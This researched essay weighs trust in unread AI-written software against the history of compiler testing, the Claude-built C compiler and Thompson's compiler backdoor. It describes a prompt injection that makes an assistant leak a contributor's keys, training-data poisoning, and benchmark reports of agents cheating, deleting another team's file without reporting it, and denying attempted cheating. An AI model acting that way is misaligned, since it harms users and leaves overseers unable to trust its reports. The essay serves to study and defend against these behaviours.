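# What the history of trusted compilers says about AI-written software that nobody reads

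## Compilers, source code and software nobody reads

A compiler is a program that translates source code, the program text that people read and edit, into a binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Programmers write source code and read each other's, but hardly any of them look at the binary, and fewer still have looked inside the compiler that made it. Yet they rely on both, as does everyone who uses the program. Such a binary is an unread artifact, meaning something that people depend on but no person has inspected.

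AI models write most of the source code at some companies, and some of the engineers who direct those models have stopped reading it. Defenders of the practice point out that people stopped reading the output of compilers long ago. The comparison is worth examining, partly because the history of compilers is well documented. Over the past four decades, researchers have tested compilers with random programs, hidden a backdoor in one, rebuilt them by separate routes to look for tampering, and proved one correct. Each of these efforts depended on particular conditions, which AI-written software may or may not meet.

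### One function, from text to machine code

A very small example comes from Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an essay that the software security firm published in December 2025. It is a function in the programming language C:

```c
int increment(int n) {
    return n + 1;
}
```

The function takes a whole number, n, and gives back the next one. A compiler parses this text, checks that the types fit together, and picks instructions for a particular kind of processor. For the x86-64 chips in most servers, with optimization switched on, the widely used compiler GCC typically produces two:

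```
lea eax, [rdi+1]
ret
```

This is assembly language, a readable notation for machine instructions. On Linux, the calling program puts the argument in `rdi`, a register (a storage slot inside the processor), and reads the answer from another register, `eax`. The first instruction, `lea`, adds 1 to the argument and puts the result in `eax`. `lea` was designed to compute memory addresses, but compilers also use it for arithmetic because it adds and copies in one step. The second instruction returns control to the caller. An assembler turns the two lines into four bytes, 8D 47 01 C3 in hexadecimal. A linker then joins those bytes to the rest of the program and fills in the addresses that the parts use to refer to each other. The compiler, assembler, linker and other programs used in this process make up the toolchain.

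A person can check a compiler's output by eye for a single function. Matthew Godbolt's Compiler Explorer displays the compiled result as the user types. *Walking around the compiler* describes how it also highlights, where it can, which source code produced which part of the output. This works for a function that compiles to two instructions, but a web browser has many millions, and an optimizing compiler will have merged, reordered and deleted much of what the programmer wrote.

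Whether the translation is right depends on what `increment` should do. A specification states what a program must do, separately from the program itself, and a formal specification states it in mathematics. "Return n plus one" is incomplete as a specification, because an `int` on these machines goes no higher than 2,147,483,647. For that input, the C standard leaves the behavior undefined, so the compiler may produce anything. The `lea` instruction wraps around to −2,147,483,648, but elsewhere the compiler may assume that overflow never occurs. If a programmer tests whether n + 1 is greater than n to catch overflow, an optimizing compiler can replace the test with "yes" and still comply with the standard. So a correct compiler preserves the meaning that the language standard gives to the source code, which may differ from what the programmer intended.

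The compiler is itself a binary, and another compiler produced it. Many compilers are self-hosting, which means that their developers write them in the language they compile and use an older copy to build the new one. Bootstrapping a toolchain means building it from an earlier or simpler one, going back to some starting program that people have to take as given. All of this belongs to the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not check. Someone who reads `increment` and concludes that the running program will add one correctly is trusting the toolchain, the older compilers behind it, the operating system and the processor, no matter how carefully they read the source code.

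### Honest error and sabotage

Software that nobody inspects can fail because someone or something made a mistake, or because someone arranged for it to fail.

Trail of Bits describes a good example of an honest error. A developer ran Vendetect, the firm's tool for finding code that one project has copied from another, and it crashed. The developer asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for help. Claude attributed the crash to a recursive function, one that calls itself, because deep recursion in Python can exhaust the memory set aside for it. It submitted a rewrite with a long, confident explanation, which the reviewing engineer, who had written the original function, found plausible. The rewrite stopped the crash, but the tool's output was now empty and its tests failed. The recursion had never gone more than a few levels deep. The crash was actually caused by two files in the developer's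 own project whose names differed only in capitalization, which a Mac's file system treats as the same name by default.

*Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, a Cambridge lecture (Khachaturov, 2026), describes a form of sabotage in which an attacker hides a comment in the introductory file of an open-source project. When a contributor asks an AI assistant what the project does, the comment instructs the assistant to find the contributor's secret keys and put them into the web address of an image. Requesting the image sends the keys to the attacker. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. In *Schneier on LLM vulnerabilities, agentic AI, and "trusting trust"* (2025), the C++ specialist Herb Sutter relays a slower version from the security expert Bruce Schneier, in which an attacker plants text where a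 future model's training data will pick it up and exploits the result years later. Schneier, whom Sutter quotes, considers this a return of Ken Thompson's 1984 warning about compilers with hidden backdoors.

Honest errors and sabotage call for different defenses. If an honest fault appears on one input in a thousand, scattered at random, the probability that ten thousand random tests all miss it is 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If a saboteur makes the fault appear only when the input is one particular 64-bit number, the same ten thousand tests have roughly one chance in 1.8 quadrillion of hitting it. Honest errors can also be rare, but a saboteur can deliberately put a fault where the tests don't reach.

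An unintentional error can make a deliberate attack possible. Language models occasionally recommend software packages that do not exist. Khachaturov describes how an attacker can predict such a package's name, publish malware under it and wait for a developer to install it.

### How much code goes unread

Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's share-sale prospectus. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, adds that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much per day as in 2024, though the company does not specify what counts as a contribution.

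People may still read code that an AI wrote. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes engineers who direct and review, and an automated Claude reviewer that reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. It also predicts that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude generates it. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, discloses an interest as someone who helps build a code-writing tool. Osmani writes that a person still approves what goes in but decides case by case how closely to look, and not every line gets a careful read.

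A team at OpenAI went further, building an internal product of about a million lines in five months without writing any by hand (Lopopolo, 2026, *Harness engineering*). The team began with three engineers and later had seven. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (an AI model with tools that let it write, run and change software over many steps), wrote all the code, including the tests, and most of the review comments. People on the team may review changes but don't have to. Peter Steinberger, whom The Pragmatic Engineer introduces as the creator of the AI agent OpenClaw, wrote in *What Changed Since May* (2025), "most code I don't read," adding that knowing how the parts fit together is usually enough.

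These accounts come from people who build or champion the tools, and they give no rate for the industry. Sutter, for one, won't commit anything but test code unless Sutter or some trusted expert has reviewed it in detail and fully understands it. Human review has always let bugs through. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over its past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, all of which its engineers had missed. Review also has purposes besides finding bugs. Osmani cites a 2013 Microsoft study that classified 570 review comments and found that only 14% concerned defects. Much of the rest was teaching, sharing context and suggesting better approaches, so a machine that finds bugs replaces only part of what human reviewers do.

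### "Do you review your compiler output?"

Supporters of unread code often put their case as that question. In a February 2026 thread quoted in Reece's *Read the code*, the app developer Steve Troughton-Smith wrote that programmers don't generally audit what their compilers generate. He said manual review of AI-written code would lapse in the same way, because "these agents are the new compilers" and prompting is the new programming. Trail of Bits heard a historical version of the argument at an engineering conference in New York. When C spread about forty years ago, some established programmers resisted it because it gave them less control than assembly language. They lost, and on this view people who insist on reading AI-written code are repeating their mistake.

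Trail of Bits replies that programmers who moved from assembly to C kept two guarantees that they lose by moving to language models. A compiler is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. It also preserves the meaning of the source code, and when it fails to, everybody agrees that it has a bug. A language model can produce different code from the same prompt on two runs, and even with its randomness set to zero, an update to the model can change the result. Manton Reece, a developer who reads everything that AI contributes to a project, makes much the same reply and adds that no compiler decides how an app should be designed.

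The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it combines determinism with correctness, and a compiler can have one without the other. A deterministic compiler with a bug that turns n + 1 into n + 2 will give everyone the same wrong program, byte for byte, on every run. Variation can also be harmless. C has built-in markers, `__DATE__` and `__TIME__`, that stamp a program with the date and time it was compiled, and xena, in *I hate compilers*, counts them among the easiest ways to get a different binary from each build by accident. Every one of those binaries can be a correct translation. Similarly, a language model could write `increment` in a dozen styles that all add one.

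Trail of Bits' own experiment shows that little of the trouble comes from variation. The firm asked three leading models of the time, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to translate `increment` into Python, and all three gave the same answer. Python's integers have no upper limit, so the new function returns 2,147,483,648 where the C version might wrap around or crash. Trail of Bits counts this as a change of meaning that all three models missed. By the C standard it is hardly an error, since the two functions agree on every input for which C defines a result. The translation is wrong only if another part of the program relies on the wrapping. The models had no specification that would show whether it does, and Trail of Bits concedes that no translator could learn this from the function alone.

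For requests in English the gap is far wider. "Add error handling to this function" might mean catching exceptions, validating inputs, returning error codes or writing to a log. Anyone who doubts a C compiler's output can check it against the C standard, but a prompt like this has no settled meaning for the code to preserve. That seems a deeper difference from compilation than randomness is. Compilers have a milder form of the same problem. Cryptographic code often has to take the same time on every input so that an attacker can't infer secrets from delays. Most languages give programmers no way to state that requirement, so an optimizing compiler can break it while translating everything else faithfully.

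Determinism is still worth having because it lets evidence accumulate. If a compiler gives the same output every time, one person's check of a build holds for everyone who repeats that build. Osmani argues that nobody can certify a language model the way engineers certified older code generators, because it doesn't reliably give the same answer twice, so trust has to come from the checks around it. As with code that people write, a team can freeze a piece of AI-written source code and examine it as closely as it likes, but the result covers only that piece, and the next change needs a new examination. Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, makes a related point about trust in compilers, that a compiler fit for production is both a piece of code and the product of a software community.

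The Trail of Bits essay judged models' error rates to be nowhere near as low as people's, but that judgment is now dated. By June 2026, many of Anthropic's staff rated Claude's code about as good as their own. This weakens the case for reading every line if the reason for reading was that the model was a poor programmer. It is no guarantee, though, and it concerns only honest mistakes. A model that rarely makes mistakes may still carry something that an attacker planted.

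### Four questions for any check

If people don't read the code, something else has to justify relying on it, whether tests, a second compiler, a proof or another model's review. Four questions help to compare such substitutes:

1. What does the check examine?
2. Against what does it compare the thing examined?
3. Who or what carries it out?
4. What must people trust for the check to count?

Anthropic's automated reviewer examines proposed changes to source code, so it can't detect a fault that the toolchain introduces later. It looks for bugs, security flaws and other defects, which is a looser standard than checking each change against a specification of what it should do. Claude carries out the review, mostly on code that Claude wrote, so anyone who treats a clean review as strong evidence must trust that author and reviewer don't share the same blind spots and that nobody has tampered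 with the model behind both. By Osmani's account, engineers mark fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect, but that figure covers only the problems it reports. In the retrospective test, which measured the problems it would have let through, it missed about two thirds.

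## Ordinary compilers and an AI-written one: trust from use and testing

### FORTRAN's doubters

Before 1954 almost all programmers wrote machine code or assembly language by hand. "Automatic programming" systems did part of this work for them, but made the computer run five or ten times slower. John Backus, who led the IBM team that built the FORTRAN compiler, recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that this experience had convinced programmers that no machine could write efficient programs. When the team described its plans to customers in late 1954 and early 1955, most were skeptical, above all of the claim that compiled programs would run fast.

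The doubts Backus reports were about speed rather than correctness, so the team concentrated on making compiled programs fast. It believed customers might well reject FORTRAN if its output ran only half as fast as handwritten code. For example, the simple way to step through a table of numbers uses a multiplication to find each entry in memory, but a good programmer would just add a fixed amount to the previous address. One part of the compiler analyzed a program's loops to find where it could do the same. The team expected to finish in about six months and took more than two years.

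Some programmers did study the compiler's output, and its efficiency startled them. Even the compiler team found jumps that matched no statement in the source code and formulas rearranged beyond recognition, though whoever had written the relevant part of the compiler could explain them. So the optimization that won customers over also made the output harder to check by eye.

Users found many of the faults. IBM sent FORTRAN to the owners of its 704 computer in April 1957, and until late that summer a team member named Hal Stern received telegrams, letters and phone calls about bugs. Stern passed each one to the colleague responsible for that part of the compiler, then sent punched correction cards to every installation. Each installation also got a copy of the "Tome", a complete listing of the compiler four or five inches thick, so anyone who doubted the compiler could in principle read its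 code.

A survey of 26 installations in April 1958 found that more than half used FORTRAN for most of their problems. In the *Transcript of Question and Answer Section* from a conference on the history of programming languages, Backus says it caught on so fast mainly because of economics. Programming and debugging had made up as much as three quarters of the cost of running a computer. In the same transcript, an early user at General Motors describes moving the freshly compiled cards from the punch to the reader, pressing "GO" and hoping. Nobody had shown that FORTRAN translated correctly, but it saved money and ran fast, and when one customer hit a bug, all of them got the correction.

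Later compilers kept this arrangement, but public bug trackers replaced Stern's telegrams, and developers built up fixed collections of test programs that each new version had to pass. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reported that such test suites were by then the main way of testing compilers, and showed how much they missed.

### What random programs found

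Yang and colleagues, at the University of Utah, wrote a program called Csmith that generates random C programs. Their harness compiles each one with several compilers, runs the resulting binaries and compares their output. This is called differential testing, which means giving the same input to several programs that should agree and investigating any difference. If two compilers disagree, at least one is wrong, and with three or more a majority vote suggests which. The testers don't need to know the right answer in advance, but the method would miss a mistake that all the compilers shared.

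The hard part is generating programs that have only one right answer. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behavior, including integer overflow, and 52 more cases where a compiler may choose among several options. A test program that relied on any of these could make two correct compilers disagree. Csmith builds a program piece by piece, picking each construct at random from those that C's grammar allows at that point. It then analyzes the new piece and discards it if it might rely on one of these behaviors. Where it can't determine this in advance, it adds a runtime check, for example before an addition that might overflow. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a single number computed from the final values of its variables.

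The paper opens with a function that compares 1 with 255 and should report that 1 is not larger. The version of GCC in one release of Ubuntu Linux compiled it to report the opposite, at every optimization level. That version was heavily patched, and the standard release of GCC didn't have the bug.

Over three years the group reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler it tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. GCC's developers gave 25 of their bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. The bugs in the two main open-source compilers, GCC and LLVM, fell as follows:

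| Stage of the compiler | GCC | LLVM |
|---|---|---|
| Front end (reads and checks the source code) | 0 | 10 |
| Middle end (optimizes, whatever the processor) | 49 | 75 |
| Back end (produces code for a particular processor) | 17 | 74 |
| Unclassified | 13 | 43 |
| Total | 79 | 202 |

Most of GCC's bugs were in the optimizers. A typical optimization analyzes the code, checks that a change would be safe and then makes it. The most common root cause was a safety check that allowed an unsafe change.

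GCC's own test suite already executed about 75% of the compiler's lines, a measure called test coverage. Adding 10,000 random programs raised coverage by less than half a percentage point, yet random programs kept exposing bugs that the suite had missed. Many of those bugs were probably in lines that the suite had executed many times, but never under the combination of conditions that triggered them.

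CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved most of it correct, did much better. Csmith found six wrong-code bugs in an unproved part of the front end, and a handful of crashes. It found two more bugs where the developers' description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number. But it found none of the middle-end bugs that it had found in every other compiler. After CompCert's developers had dealt with the early reports, the group spent about six CPU-years (six years of one processor's time) testing the version then in development and found no wrong-code errors.

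### Whether the bugs mattered

Programmers had used these compilers for years without constant disaster, despite hundreds of bugs, so perhaps random programs find only bugs that real programs never trigger. Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*. They took 45 wrong-code bugs that LLVM's developers had already fixed. Fuzzers, which test programs with random inputs, had found 27 of them, and users or a verification tool had found the other 18. For each bug, they built 309 packages from the Debian operating system, over 10 million lines of code, with the compiler versions from just before and just after the fix, and compared the binaries.

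Almost half of the fuzzer-found bugs changed the binary of at least one package, usually in a tiny fraction of its functions. When the researchers ran the packages' own test suites, those changes caused two test failures. The 18 bugs found by other means caused one failure. The researchers examined some of the altered code by hand and found that the changes either made no difference or would matter only in very specific circumstances. They conclude that wrong-code bugs in a mature compiler seldom affect real applications, and that fuzzer-found bugs matter at least as much as the ones users report.

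This is decent evidence that trust in compilers was roughly warranted, at least for ordinary software. It fits the argument, which Marcozzi and colleagues discuss, that regular testing and intensive use expose the serious bugs, so the remaining ones tend to be obscure. But the study relied mainly on the packages' own test suites and did not consider security. Yang and colleagues also know of eight cases in which application developers independently ran into a wrong-code bug that Csmith had already found.

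Heavy use also often fails to expose bugs that rarely do visible damage. In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, compiler engineer Justin Lebar (2026) describes having AI agents, fifty at a time, read the source code of LLVM, one of the most heavily used compilers in the world. They reported almost two plausible bugs a minute in the part that targets x86 processors, but Lebar had checked only some 30 of the reports by the time of writing and says the agents are sometimes wrong. One of the bugs he checked could make LLVM turn an atomic store, a write to memory that has to happen in a single step, into two separate writes. Lebar estimated that this would do no harm 99% of the time and corrupt data the other 1%, and that a team that ran into it would have great trouble tracing the damage back to the compiler. The agents found the bug during an afternoon's work that cost more than $10,000.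 A few days later, Lebar added that a newer model seemed to cut the cost per serious bug to about a fifth.

### What a clean run of tests supports

How much trust can testing justify? Suppose a program fails on a fraction *p* of its inputs, and each test is a random draw from those inputs. The probability that *n* tests in a row all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

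For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so the solution is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were higher than that, the chance of at least one test failing would have been more than 95%. So after *n* clean runs, 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For example, 3,000 clean runs support the claim that the program fails on no more than about 0.1% of inputs. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't establish that.

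The bound becomes impractical for software that must almost never fail. Suppose an aircraft's control system may fail at most once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need about 340 years. If engineers changed the software during that time, they would strictly have to start the test again.

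Testing has to start again with each new version because the error rate can change greatly. Yang and colleagues compiled a million random programs with successive versions of LLVM. Version 1.9 produced wrong code for about 0.2% of them, version 2.4 for 7.5% and version 2.8 for 0.0002%. Someone who still relied on the figure for version 1.9 after upgrading to 2.4 would have underestimated the error rate by a factor of more than 30.

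The bound also assumes that future inputs resemble the tested ones. In 2011, Csmith's test programs contained no text strings, floating-point numbers (the usual way to store fractions) or recursion, so a million clean runs put no limit on a compiler's failure rate on programs that use them. Testers can reduce this problem for accidental errors by making the tests more like real use, but sabotage defeats the assumption altogether. An attacker who knew Csmith's limits could tie a backdoor to a particular text string, so that the compiler passed every random test but always failed on the attacker's program.

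### A compiler that Claude wrote

A compiler with none of this history appeared in February 2026. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch in Rust. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, put each copy in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. Each copy claimed a task by writing a small file into a shared folder, did the work, merged its changes with the others' and moved on to another task. No copy was in charge. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000, and produced about 100,000 lines of code.

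Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests. The agents would work to pass whatever tests they were given, so the tests had to be nearly perfect or, as Carlini puts it, "Claude will solve the wrong problem." Carlini collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs, and added new tests after seeing where the agents went wrong. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added an automatic check to block changes that broke working code.

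The Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, is a single huge program, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. To solve this, Carlini used GCC as a reference. A script compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting kernel worked, Claude's compiler had compiled its files correctly. If it didn't, the script moved some of those files back to GCC to narrow down which ones caused the failure. Each agent could then work on a different bug in a different file.

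The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three families of processors, as well as the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's torture test. Carlini also reports that the compiler's own assembler and linker still had bugs, and that its output with every optimization on ran less efficiently than GCC's with every optimization off. The code it generated for one early step in starting Linux on x86 machines was over 60 kilobytes, but Linux allows only 32, so the compiler uses GCC for that step.

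Outsiders soon tried the AI-written compiler on programs it had not been tested on before. Regehr (2026) cites a report on the project's GitHub page in which the compiler silently produced wrong code for 14 of 101 programs generated by Csmith and 5 of 101 generated by YARPGen, a similar tool. John Regehr, who helped create Csmith, considered most of the bugs elementary, the kind a programmer would make by writing a C compiler without reading the standard closely. In one case, the compiler applied a division shortcut to numbers above 2,147,483,647, the largest number for which the shortcut is valid. Regehr doubts that GCC ever had a bug like these in all the years of testing it, since random testers mostly find bugs in a production compiler's optimizers.

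A compiler that passes 99% of its test suites and gets 14% of random programs wrong has been fitted to its tests, whether or not anyone intended it. Regehr ran YARPGen, cut each failing program down to a few lines and asked OpenAI's Codex to fix the bug. After only 11 fixes, the compiler produced no wrong code for about 200,000 YARPGen programs in an overnight run. It also produced none for about 200,000 Csmith programs, which is stronger evidence because Regehr had not used Csmith to guide the fixes. By the 3/*n* rule, the Csmith result puts the failure rate on programs of that kind below about 0.0015%, or 1 in 67,000.

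Regehr did not try to understand the fixes, writing "I don't care to try to understand a vibe coded C compiler." The evidence for the repaired compiler therefore comes from testing alone, and it covers only the parts of C that the two generators use. Regehr expects more bugs in the rest of the language. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reviewed the original compiler's code and was generally impressed. An early-2026 model wrote that compiler, so its error rate shouldn't be used to judge what AI models can do now. The gap between results on the tests that guided the work and results on the tests that came afterward is more likely to persist.

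### Tests in place of reading

Few people would run a business on Claude's compiler, and Carlini never proposed it. Robert C. Martin, whose book *Clean Code* taught many programmers to care about readable code, went further with working software. In a post of July 23, 2026, Martin wrote that the only way to benefit from the speed of AI agents was to "not read any of the code written by my agents". Martin instead put the agents under what the post calls extreme constraints: several kinds of tests, quality measurements, checks of test coverage and mutation testing, in which a tool plants small faults in a program to see whether the tests catch them. Martin had "very high confidence" in code that passed all of these.

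In *Releasing AI-generated software*, the programmer and author Mark Seemann (2026) quotes the post and admits that his knee-jerk response was to ask how anyone would know the code is correct without reading it. He then concedes that reading never settled that either, since bugs slip past careful reviewers all the time. AI-driven development only has to do better than people did, and Seemann sees no inherent barrier to that, though he doesn't claim it has happened yet. He worries more about liability. If unread code causes serious harm, a court can't punish a language model, so it will look for the person who approved the release. Seemann also notes that Martin has since backed away from using this harness of checks.

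Reading may work even less well for AI-written code. Programmers have to understand an unfamiliar system before they can change it by hand. Spinellis points out in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that reviewers can approve a change without understanding it, while believing that they do. Models also write code that looks plausible when it is wrong, and people tend to check less carefully when a recommendation comes from a machine.

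Osmani takes up the same issue in reply to another programmer, Thorsten Ball, who predicted that code review will die. Osmani thinks how fast a team can stop reading code depends on how hard it is to check unread work and to undo a failure that the checks miss. Lebar's case was easy by that standard. Lebar never read the AI-written fuzzer that found some 80 programs that Nvidia's compiler gets wrong. This hardly mattered, because each program can be run to show the fault, and a bug in the fuzzer would mostly waste time or leave other bugs unfound. An unread payroll system is riskier, because a wrong payment may look just like a right one.

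Martin's constraints are stricter than those applied to many human-written programs. But coverage and mutation testing measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. They can't show that a test checks for the wrong behavior, or that nobody thought to test some situation. Seemann considers the missing test the most common mistake, even among programmers who write their tests first. Csmith could make up for missing tests because other compilers supplied the right answer for any program it generated, but Martin's list includes nothing equivalent.

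### Agents that cheat

Tests written in advance have another weakness when the programmer is an AI agent, because the agent may try to pass them by any means that works. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup launched in December 2026, includes the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the lowest rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the highest was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), adds rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

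Faisal explains that Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Since the definition covers more than gaming tests, the percentages don't translate directly into a rate of faked test results, but they do show that the choice of model matters a great deal.

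Asking the agent afterward whether it cheated is not much help. In cybersecurity exercises with explicit limits, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and said it was wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists cheating rates including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each.

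Suppose an agent can see all 3,000 tests in a suite and writes a program containing a table of the expected answers. The program passes every test but is useless for any other input. The 3/*n* rule would suggest a failure rate below 0.1%, but the rule holds only if the tests did not influence the program. An honest agent that keeps revising until every test passes also weakens the evidence, though less severely, as the results for Claude's compiler suggest.

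A team can fix much of this by holding back some tests, or better, by generating new ones after the agent has finished and running them in an environment the agent can't access. Csmith generates new test programs for every run. Gray Swan similarly keeps its own test items private so that they don't end up in models' training data.

### Whether the evidence adds up

Trust in ordinary compilers grew as users reported bugs and developers fixed them for everyone. When one FORTRAN customer sent a telegram about a bug, every installation got the correction, and a bug report against GCC today benefits everyone who installs the next release. Developers also change a mature compiler gradually, so most of the code that last year's users exercised is still in this year's version. The 3/*n* rule doesn't strictly carry over between versions, as LLVM's swings show, but a long record is still some evidence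 that the current version is reliable.

An AI-written program that only one company uses gets far less use. If 50 people each use an internal tool three times a day, it will have 3,000 clean runs after 20 working days without a failure. That is enough for the 0.1% bound, provided that someone would have noticed a failure. If an agent rewrites the tool every night, each version gets only 150 runs, and the bound is 2%. People don't read the code because agents write it so fast, but that speed also shortens the time in which use could show that the code works.

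Trust could also come from counting a model's programs instead of one program's runs. If 3,000 programs from the same model had all turned out sound, there would be some reason to trust the next one, provided that someone had established that each was sound, the next task resembled the earlier ones, and the model had not changed. Carlini set the same compiler project for successive Claude models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not build any large real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that built Linux. The models improved, but the changes also made one model's record a poor guide to the next model's work.

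AI can make up for some of the missing years of use by making testing easier. Regehr's overnight run gave Claude's compiler more test programs than many human-written tools ever get, and Lebar's agents worked through LLVM faster than any team of people could. However, a C compiler is about the easiest large program to test in this way. It has a written standard, test suites built up over decades, two free generators of random programs and, in GCC, a trusted reference that gives the right answer for almost any test. A company that asks an agent for a new booking system or a tool to sort insurance claims usually has no existing program to compare it with, and has to decide for itself what the right answers are.

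## Thompson's compiler with a hidden backdoor

Random programs expose accidental faults in compilers. Ken Thompson, who created Unix with Dennis Ritchie at Bell Labs, deliberately put a fault into a C compiler and left no trace of it in the source code. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explains the method in three stages, the first two of which are harmless.

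### A program that prints itself

The lecture starts with an old student exercise, which is to write a program whose output is an exact copy of its own source code. A plain print statement can't do this. It would have to contain its own text in quotation marks, and that text would have to contain the quoted text again, and so on forever. The solution is to store the text once and use it twice. Here is a short version in Python:

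```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program. The second line prints the template, replacing `%r` with a quoted copy of the template. `\n` starts a new line, and the doubled percent sign prints as a single one. The output is the same two lines as the program.

Thompson's own example was in C and much longer. He pointed out two properties of such programs that he would need later: another program can easily write them, and they can contain any amount of extra material, which they copy along with everything else.

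### A compiler that learns a number

A self-hosting compiler can keep a fact in its binary after the fact has disappeared from its source code. In C, programmers write `\n` for the character that starts a new line, and the compiler has to turn this into the character's numeric code, usually 10. Its source code does this with a line that amounts to "if the letter after the backslash is n, return `\n`". This works, though it looks circular, because the existing compiler binary that translates the line already contains the number.

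Suppose the developers want to add `\v`, for a vertical tab. They can't write the equivalent line yet, because the existing binary would reject `\v` as an error. So for one build they write the number instead:

```c
if (c == 'v') return 11;
```

They compile this and install the new binary. Now `\v` is legal, and they can make the line look like its neighbors:

```c
if (c == 'v') return '\v';
```

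The number 11 no longer appears in this line of the source code, but each compiler binary copies it into the next. Thompson called this "as close to a 'learning' program as I have seen." Someone who read only the final source code couldn't tell whether the binary returned 11 or 12.

### A compiler that inserts a backdoor

Thompson then used the same method to hide a backdoor in the compiler. He first added code that detected when the compiler was compiling the Unix login program and produced an altered version that accepted either the user's real password or one Thompson had chosen. Anyone who glanced at the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second piece of code, which detected when the compiler was compiling itself and inserted both pieces into the new compiler.

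He compiled this version, installed the binary as the official compiler, and deleted both additions from the source code. The builds then go as follows:

| Source code | Compiler binary used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler with both additions | Clean | Infected compiler A |
| Compiler with the additions deleted | A | Infected compiler B |
| Login program, unaltered | B | Login program with a backdoor |

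The second row is surprising because compiler A receives clean source code, matches it against the pattern for a compiler, and inserts both additions while translating it. Thompson had deleted the additions from the source files, so A has to generate them from its own binary, including the part that does the generating. This is why he needed the self-printing program. Compiler B therefore contains both additions and will treat the next version the same way.

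If Thompson had left out the second addition, B would have been an honest compiler, and rebuilding the login program with it would have removed the backdoor. With both additions, an administrator can read every line of source code, find nothing wrong, rebuild the compiler and the login program, and still have the backdoor. Ordinary testing probably wouldn't reveal it either, because the login program works normally for every password but one, and the compiler translates other programs correctly.

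### From Multics to Bell Labs

Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force critique of Multics, an earlier operating system, but could not find the document's title. The document was Karger and Schell's *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), in which the two Air Force officers reported how they had broken into the system.

The officers had planted a backdoor, or "trap door", in the copy of Multics at MIT by changing the binary of one routine. The change did not show up in the source code, but recompiling the routine would erase it. The officers learned that the next version of Multics would include a recompiled copy of the routine, so they moved the trap door to another one. The trap door let anyone who supplied a 72-bit password read or change the most protected part of the system's memory. They estimated that the whole effort took 18 hours of work and $80 of computer time. Honeywell, which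 sold Multics, later removed the trap door by recompiling the routine that contained it.

Karger and Schell saw that an attacker could get around this by putting the trap door in the compiler. Most of the core of Multics was written in PL/I, and so was the PL/I compiler. A tampered compiler could insert trap doors into the core, and also into new versions of itself whenever it was recompiled. They estimated that this might cost five times as much as their own break-ins, and remarked that even several hundred times as much would be a nominal sum to a foreign agent.

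Thompson built a working example, probably in early 1975, according to Russ Cox's *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* (2025). Cox, who led the development of the Go programming language for more than a decade, published an annotated copy of the original code in 2023 with Thompson's permission. The code consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. Cox also wrote an emulator of 1970s Unix to run it, according to *Trusting Trust*, a page of online notes on the affair.

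Thompson also used the backdoor on colleagues. In a 1982 post that Plotnick (1983) retrieved from an archive for *Need trojan horse info*, Ritchie wrote that they had installed it on another system at Bell Labs, where it lasted several months. By this account, Thompson had changed the C preprocessor, which prepares source code for compilation. The backdoor switched itself off when a programmer used the option for inspecting the preprocessor's output. Ritchie promised that no distributed version of Unix had ever included it.

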